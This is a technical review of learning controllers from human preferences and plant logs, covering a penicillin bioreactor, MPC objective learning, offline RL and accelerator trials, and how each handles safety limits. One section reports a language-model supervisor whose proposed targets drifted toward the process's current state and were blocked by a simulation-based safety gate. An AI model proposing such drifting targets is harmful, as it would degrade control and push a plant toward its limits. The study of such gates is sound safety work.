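In this reactor, microorganisms consume a nutrient, called the substrate, to grow and make penicillin. Every minute for 150 minutes, the controller decides how fast to feed in more substrate. The state consists of the liquid volume and the concentrations of biomass (the microorganisms), substrate and penicillin. More biomass produces penicillin faster but needs more oxygen, so the biomass concentration must stay below 3.7 moles per litre. Overfeeding slows growth because it makes the substrate concentration too high.

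An MPC controller that plans 20 minutes ahead handles this small process well. On larger processes the repeated optimisation can take too long, so engineers sometimes train a neural network to copy the controller's decisions. Gerold and colleagues trained such a network on 25,000 data points, intending to leave room for improvement, and used it as the starting policy.

They cut 350 ten-minute segments from simulated runs and showed pairs of them to the expert. The expert's choices followed some regular patterns, which the researchers turned into rules for labelling pairs automatically:

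- A segment that exceeds the biomass limit loses to one that does not, and two that exceed it tie.
- A substrate concentration of 1 mole per litre or more counts against a segment.
- A segment that begins with more penicillin than the other one ends with wins.

The expert judged the remaining pairs. The interesting ones required weighing more penicillin now against more biomass, which should speed up production later. The final dataset held 2,133 labels, but the paper does not report how many came from the expert.

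The researchers compared three rewards. The hand-written reward is the penicillin concentration minus a penalty for abrupt changes in feed and a penalty, weighted by 20, for violating the biomass limit. The preference reward is the average of three networks fitted to the labels. The hybrid reward is the hand-written reward plus the output of a network trained so that the sum fits the labels. For each reward, they trained 25 policies with different random seeds, all starting from the copy, and reported the best three.

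The table gives the results over 100 batches with different starting conditions, 15,000 control steps in total. The return is the hand-written reward without its penalty for violations. The last four rows come from two further experiments, one on segment length and one on training without a reward model.

| Controller | Return, best policy | Return, average of best three | Steps over the limit, each of the three |
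|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 116.2 | – | 0 (one controller) |
| Neural copy of MPC | 96.4 | – | 3 (one controller) |
| Preference reward, 10-step segments | 106.8 | 105.6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Hand-written reward | 108.9 | 106.3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Hybrid reward | 110.1 | 105.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Preference reward, 5-step segments | 101.7 | 98.3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Preference reward, 20-step segments | 111.5 | 107.4 | 283, 171, 0 |
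| Preference reward, mixed lengths | 108.4 | 108.3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 112.2 | 111.1 | 1,857, 4,376, 1,575 |

The preference reward closed about half of the gap between the copy and the MPC controller. The ranking of the first three rewards is much less certain. Gerold and colleagues conclude that the hybrid reward did best, but its lead comes from a single policy, and the average of its best three policies is the lowest of the group. The return varied by about 20 between starting conditions, which gives each average a standard error of about 2. The comparison also favours the hand-written reward, because its policies learned to maximise nearly the same quantity as the return.

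The networks learned to penalize high substrate concentrations, which do not directly affect the hand-written reward. During development, some policies got stuck feeding far too much substrate. After the researchers added segments from these failed policies to the comparisons, both the preference reward and the hybrid reward scored high substrate concentrations lower.

### Segment length and the biomass limit

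The reward model has only six inputs, so the researchers could plot its output and check whether the reward fell at the limit of 3.7 moles per litre. With ten-step segments, there was no clear drop. As with other labels for whole segments, a penalty for a violation also counts against the steps just before the violation. Those steps have a high biomass concentration, which is good for production as long as it stays below the limit.

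Gerold and colleagues therefore repeated the labelling with segments of 5 and 20 steps, collecting the same number of labels each time. With 5 steps, the learned reward dropped just before the limit and the penalty was much larger. The resulting policies never exceeded the limit, but they produced less penicillin, because five minutes is too short for anyone to see the benefit of more biomass. With 20 steps, the expert could see how steeply the penicillin concentration was rising and often preferred the segment with more biomass. The reward model mainly rewarded biomass and did not locate the limit accurately. Two of the three best policies exceeded the limit, one on 171 steps and the other on 283.

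A dataset split equally among all three lengths, with the same total number of labels, gave the most consistent result in the study. All three policies had returns of about 108, and none broke the limit. This supports mixing lengths when comparisons must convey both a limit and a slow benefit. However, the study covered only one process and one expert, and an engineer who knows that the limit is 3.7 does not need to teach it through comparisons.

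### Why direct optimisation overshot

The last row of the table comes from a relative of direct preference optimisation that has no reference policy. It measures how far the policy's actions are from the recorded actions in each segment. If $d_w$ is this distance for the preferred segment and $d_l$ for the other, the loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\big(1+e^{\,d_w-\lambda d_l}\big), \qquad 0<\lambda<1 .$$

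With $\lambda = 1$, the policy could drift away from both segments without raising the loss, the flaw that Shan and colleagues found in direct preference optimisation. With $\lambda$ below 1, increasing both distances by the same amount raises the loss. The result was sensitive to $\lambda$, so the researchers tried several values and reported the best three policies.

These policies had the highest returns of any fine-tuned controllers, but they spent 10% to 29% of all steps above the limit. The MPC controller produces the most penicillin by bringing the biomass up to just below 3.7 and holding it there. The directly optimised policy learned the same behaviour but settled slightly too high. On average it exceeded the limit by 0.013 to 0.022 moles per litre, or about half a percent.

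The loss penalizes the policy equally for feeding slightly more or slightly less than the recorded action, even though only feeding too much breaks the limit. In the model's equations, biomass falls only when new feed dilutes it, and the plotted runs add just a few litres to about 120. A policy that overshoots early therefore stays over the limit for much of the batch, so small errors add up to thousands of steps over the limit. The overshoot also raises the return, because the extra biomass makes more penicillin.

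Half a percent may be harmless if the limit already includes a margin. An engineer could also build a margin into the recordings by running the MPC controller with a limit slightly below 3.7.

### What 100 clean batches establish

If a policy completes 100 batches without a violation, its true violation rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, assuming the policy was not chosen for its clean record. If all 25 policies trained on one reward violated the limit in 3% of batches, independently of each other, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one of them would finish 100 batches without a violation. The paper does not give the criterion for choosing the three best policies, so it is hard to correct for this.

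The starting copy exceeded the limit on only three steps, so in at most three of 100 batches. A drop from three batches to none could easily be chance. The experiment therefore shows that preference training can raise the return without obviously increasing violations, but not that it makes the controller safe.

Gerold and colleagues used neither a KL penalty nor a filter, although their process would suit a filter well. Let $X$ and $S$ be the biomass and substrate concentrations, and let $Y$ be the amount of biomass that grows from one unit of substrate. If the feed stops, the remaining substrate can add at most $YS$ to the biomass. This gives a control barrier function,

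$$h = 3.7 - X - YS ,$$

which cannot fall while the feed is off. A permitted action therefore always exists. Working out $dh/dt$ from the reactor's equations turns the usual condition $dh/dt \ge -\alpha h$ into a cap on the feed rate $u$:

$$u \le \frac{V(\alpha h + q)}{Y S_{\text{in}} - X - YS} ,$$

where $V$ is the volume, $S_{\text{in}}$ is the substrate concentration of the feed, and $q$ is the rate at which penicillin production uses up substrate, multiplied by $Y$. The denominator is positive because the feed is much richer in substrate than the tank. Even at $h = 0$ the controller may keep replacing the substrate that goes into penicillin.

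This filter needs only one line of arithmetic per minute, so it preserves the speed that was the reason for using the neural copy. In the simulation, it should remove the overshoot of the directly optimised policies, apart from small errors between decisions. On a real reactor, it would also need reliable measurements of biomass and substrate, and a margin for errors in $Y$.

### Preferences for the objective, constraints for the limit

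Another option is to keep the MPC controller and learn only its objective from people. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) fit a cost function to people's comparisons of whole trajectories. They use the Bradley-Terry model, in which people are more likely to choose the trajectory with the lower cost. The controller then minimises this cost, with the limits kept as explicit constraints. If people's answers are misleading, the controller may run the process badly, but it still plans only within the limits. As with a predictive safety filter, this protection requires an accurate model of the process and a plan that satisfies the constraints.

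The researchers tested the method on a simulation of three masses joined by springs, which the controller had to bring to rest. In the first case study, a formula supplied the preferences, so they could compare the result with a controller that knew the true objective. Controllers with random weights had an average cost 83% higher than that controller's. The learned objective was 36% worse than the true one after 20 comparisons and 1.3% worse after 1,000. Fitting took less than two seconds.

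The experiment limited only the forces the controller could apply, and any controller can respect such limits by capping its output. It shows that comparisons can recover an objective, but it does not test a limit on the state, such as a maximum temperature. Krupa and colleagues note that an arbitrary learned cost function can make the controlled system unstable, and that engineers would have to guard against this separately.

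Labelling a thousand comparisons is a lot of work for a plant operator. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by choosing the pairs more carefully. One version of the method scores each available pair by multiplying two quantities. The first is how close the predicted probability is to 50%. The second combines how much the pair differs from those already labelled with how much its two trajectories differ from each other. The difference between trajectories matters because the prediction for two nearly identical trajectories is always close to 50%, but labelling them adds almost no information. A second version creates new pairs by running the current learned controller against an older one from an unfamiliar starting state. On the simulated masses, both versions matched the preferences better than random selection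 did with the same number of questions.

The same paper argues that two trajectories should always begin in the same state. Otherwise, people will prefer the one that started closer to the target, and their preference will reveal little about how well either was controlled. The bioreactor labels have this problem. The rule favours a segment if it starts with more penicillin than the other ends with, so it mostly rewards segments from late in a batch. It teaches the reward model that penicillin is valuable, but not which feed rate is best.

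Earlier methods tuned the controller's settings directly from people's comparisons of experiments. In *Preference-based MPC calibration* (2020), an algorithm proposes new settings, such as how far ahead the controller plans, and a calibration engineer says whether the new run is better than an earlier one. Cosner and colleagues tuned the safety filter of their four-legged robot in a similar way. This approach suits a controller with only a few settings, because each comparison requires a new run.

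Wang, Xu and Jones (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop*, describe a controller that learns from user feedback while the system runs. They name building control as one application, where the occupants could give the feedback. The controller adds a small random change to its action, and the user says whether conditions are better than before. From these answers it estimates which direction is an improvement. For example, if a room becomes half a degree warmer and the occupant approves, the controller raises the setting further. Wang and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the controller converges to the user's optimum without making the plant unstable, and they support this with numerical experiments. Stability means that the system settles down rather than swinging ever more widely, but it does not by itself keep a boiler below its maximum temperature.

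### Learning from plant records

Plants also have records of past operation, which contain human skill without anyone having to answer questions. Starting up a reactor or switching it to another product has long depended on experienced operators, many of whom are retiring. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, propose a controller that learns such transitions from logs alone. From the logs it learns an estimate $\hat Q$ of future reward and a measure $\phi$ of how unfamiliar a combination of state and action is. At each step it then chooses the action that solves

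$$\max_a\ \hat Q(s,a) - \lambda_1\,\phi(s,a) - \lambda_2\,\|a-a_{\text{previous}}\|^2 .$$

The measure $\phi$ comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The network reconstructs familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a larger error indicates a less familiar combination. The last term discourages abrupt changes.

On a simulated start-up of a polymer reactor, HOFLON averaged a reward of 13,044 over 100 runs, compared with 10,135 for the logged runs and 10,583 for a policy from implicit Q-learning, a standard method for learning from fixed data. HOFLON also kept the polymer concentration and temperature closer to their targets. On a simulated paper machine changing from one grade of paper to another, it controlled ash and moisture better than the logged runs did, but paper weight slightly worse. Each decision on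 the reactor took about a quarter of a second, which is negligible because decisions are half an hour apart.

The logs came from simple automatic controllers with randomly chosen settings, not from operators, with 100 runs for each task. The experiments therefore do not test whether the method can capture an expert's skill. Conventional MPC, which some plants already use, is a fairer standard. The same paper cites full-scale polyethylene plants where MPC made product changes 25–50% faster and raised throughput by about 7%.

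The only hard limits in HOFLON are the ranges of the valves and other actuators. As with a KL penalty, a high enough estimate of future reward can outweigh the penalty on $\phi$. Familiar actions are also not necessarily safe, because some of the logged runs came close to unsafe conditions and the autoencoder learned to treat those as familiar too.

A related method corrects the actions of a trained policy. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict a cost from the state and the action, then shift each proposed action slightly in the direction that lowers this cost. They restrict the network so that, in any state, the predicted cost is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the action. Following the slope downward therefore always leads towards the lowest predicted cost.

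This restriction made the predictions less accurate but improved control. On one product change, an unrestricted network explained 99% of the variation in cost and the convex one 73%, yet corrections based on the convex network reduced the real cost more steadily. The two networks often gave opposite corrections for the coolant temperature. A network that predicts cost accurately may therefore still have a slope that is a poor guide for changing an action.

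Across three tasks on the polymer reactor, the researchers scored controllers on a scale where 0 is the worst logged run and 100 the best. The correction raised the score from 39.5 to 71.3 for a policy that simply imitated the logs, but only from 92.0 to 92.3 for a policy from implicit Q-learning. In the start-up task, the implicit Q-learning policy's average fell slightly, from 98.6 to 96.7, but its worst run improved from 72.7 to 81.1.

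The paper calls the correction a safety layer, but it lowers a cost equal to the distance from the target concentration plus the distance from the target temperature. A correction can therefore raise the temperature by 4 K if this brings the polymer concentration 5 kg/m³ closer to its target. The reaction runs away at about 365 K, which is 10 K above the target in one of the tasks, and the cost has no term for this limit. The paper suggests that the cost could also include violations of absolute limits. Even then, the correction would only reduce the predicted cost and would not ensure that the action stays within the limits.

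### A gate in front of a language model

A hard check is possible when a slow supervisor only sets targets and a conventional controller adjusts the process to meet them. Bloor and colleagues describe a learned policy that chooses an economical schedule, with an MPC controller below it that keeps the process within its constraints. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested a similar arrangement with a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the supervisor. Every five minutes, the model proposed purity targets for the two products of a simulated distillation column, and an MPC controller then adjusted the flows to reach them.

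Rosenthal placed a gate between the two. It copies the current state of the simulation, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, and checks nine limits on purities, liquid levels, flows and actuators. If the copy breaks any limit, the gate blocks the proposal and keeps the last accepted targets.

Without the gate, the language-model supervisor outperformed MPC alone only when the column started far from its normal operating point, where it reached the specification with about a third of the error. When it only had to hold the specification against disturbances, its error was about ten times that of MPC alone. In some runs, including six out of ten at one operating point, it used the state the column had drifted to as the new target. The gate reduced the 95th percentile of the error at that operating point from 11.5 to 0.77. After one line of the prompt was clarified, the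 drift occurred in none of ten runs.

The gate had three weaknesses that also concern filters for learned policies.

- The specification sat exactly on a limit, since 99% was both the target purity and the highest purity allowed. The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, and 534 of these blocks arose because normal control put the purity a tiny amount over that limit. At one operating point, the gate rejected the first proposal of all 50 runs, and with no earlier target to fall back on, the runs ended there.
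- It could not detect the start of a drift. Each early proposal was harmless for the next 30 minutes, and the danger lay in the later proposals that would follow.
- It could stop a drift but not reverse it. By the time the gate intervened, the last accepted targets had drifted too. When the model did propose returning to the specification, the gate rejected the move because the column could not make it within the limits on flow.

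A predictive safety filter handles the last problem better because it stores a backup plan, whereas Rosenthal's fallback had passed the check only from an earlier state. The test was also easy in that the gate predicted with an exact copy of the simulated column, apart from future changes in the feed. A model of a real column would have errors. Allowing for them would require wider margins, and the gate would then block even more proposals when a specification is on the limit. The experiment used no human preferences.

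### Trials on particle accelerators

Reinforcement learning has gone further on particle accelerators, where engineers have tested it on real machines. An accelerator steers and focuses its beam with many magnets that need frequent adjustment, and a badly steered beam can damage equipment. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) surveys these trials. At CERN's AWAKE experiment, a policy trained from scratch on the real beamline learned in about half an hour of beam time to correct the beam's path with 11 adjustments. At the ARES accelerator in Hamburg, policies trained only in simulation tuned the beam about ten times faster than two experienced operators, though the operators reached a slightly smaller final error.

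The rewards in these trials are calculated from measurements of the beam, such as its distance from the intended path, so nobody has to compare segments. Anzalone reports that every existing deployment handles safety by adding penalties to the reward, restarting the episode after a violation, or capping the actions, and that none gives a formal guarantee. At AWAKE, the episode restarted whenever the policy's actions went outside the operating bounds. Restarting is reasonable only if crossing the bound once does no lasting harm. Anzalone recommends average-cost constraints and control barrier functions as the next step.

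Two of the trials show problems that such a filter would face. At the KARA storage ring in Karlsruhe, the policy responds in 2.8 microseconds, which leaves almost no time for an optimisation at each step. At AWAKE, some policies needed more steps or failed when researchers tested them again weeks or months later, because the relation between magnet settings and beam had changed. A filter that relied on the old relation would also have been out of date.

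None of the chemical-process experiments described here ran on a full-scale plant. The table shows what each line of work covers.

| Work | Human feedback | Treatment of limits | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerold and colleagues | An expert's comparisons, partly automated | Learned from labels or penalised, with no check at run time | Simulated bioreactor |
| Krupa and colleagues | Comparisons, from a formula in the first case study | Explicit constraints in MPC | Simulated masses |
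| Wang and colleagues | Comparisons of consecutive moments | Guarantee of stability | Numerical experiments |
| HOFLON | None | Hard actuator ranges, penalty for unfamiliar actions | Simulated reactor and paper machine |
| Convex action correction | None | Lowers the predicted distance from the targets | Simulated reactor |
| Rosenthal | None | Nine limits checked before each change of target | Simulated distillation column |
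| Accelerator trials surveyed by Anzalone | None | Penalties, restarts and capped actions | Real accelerators and simulations |
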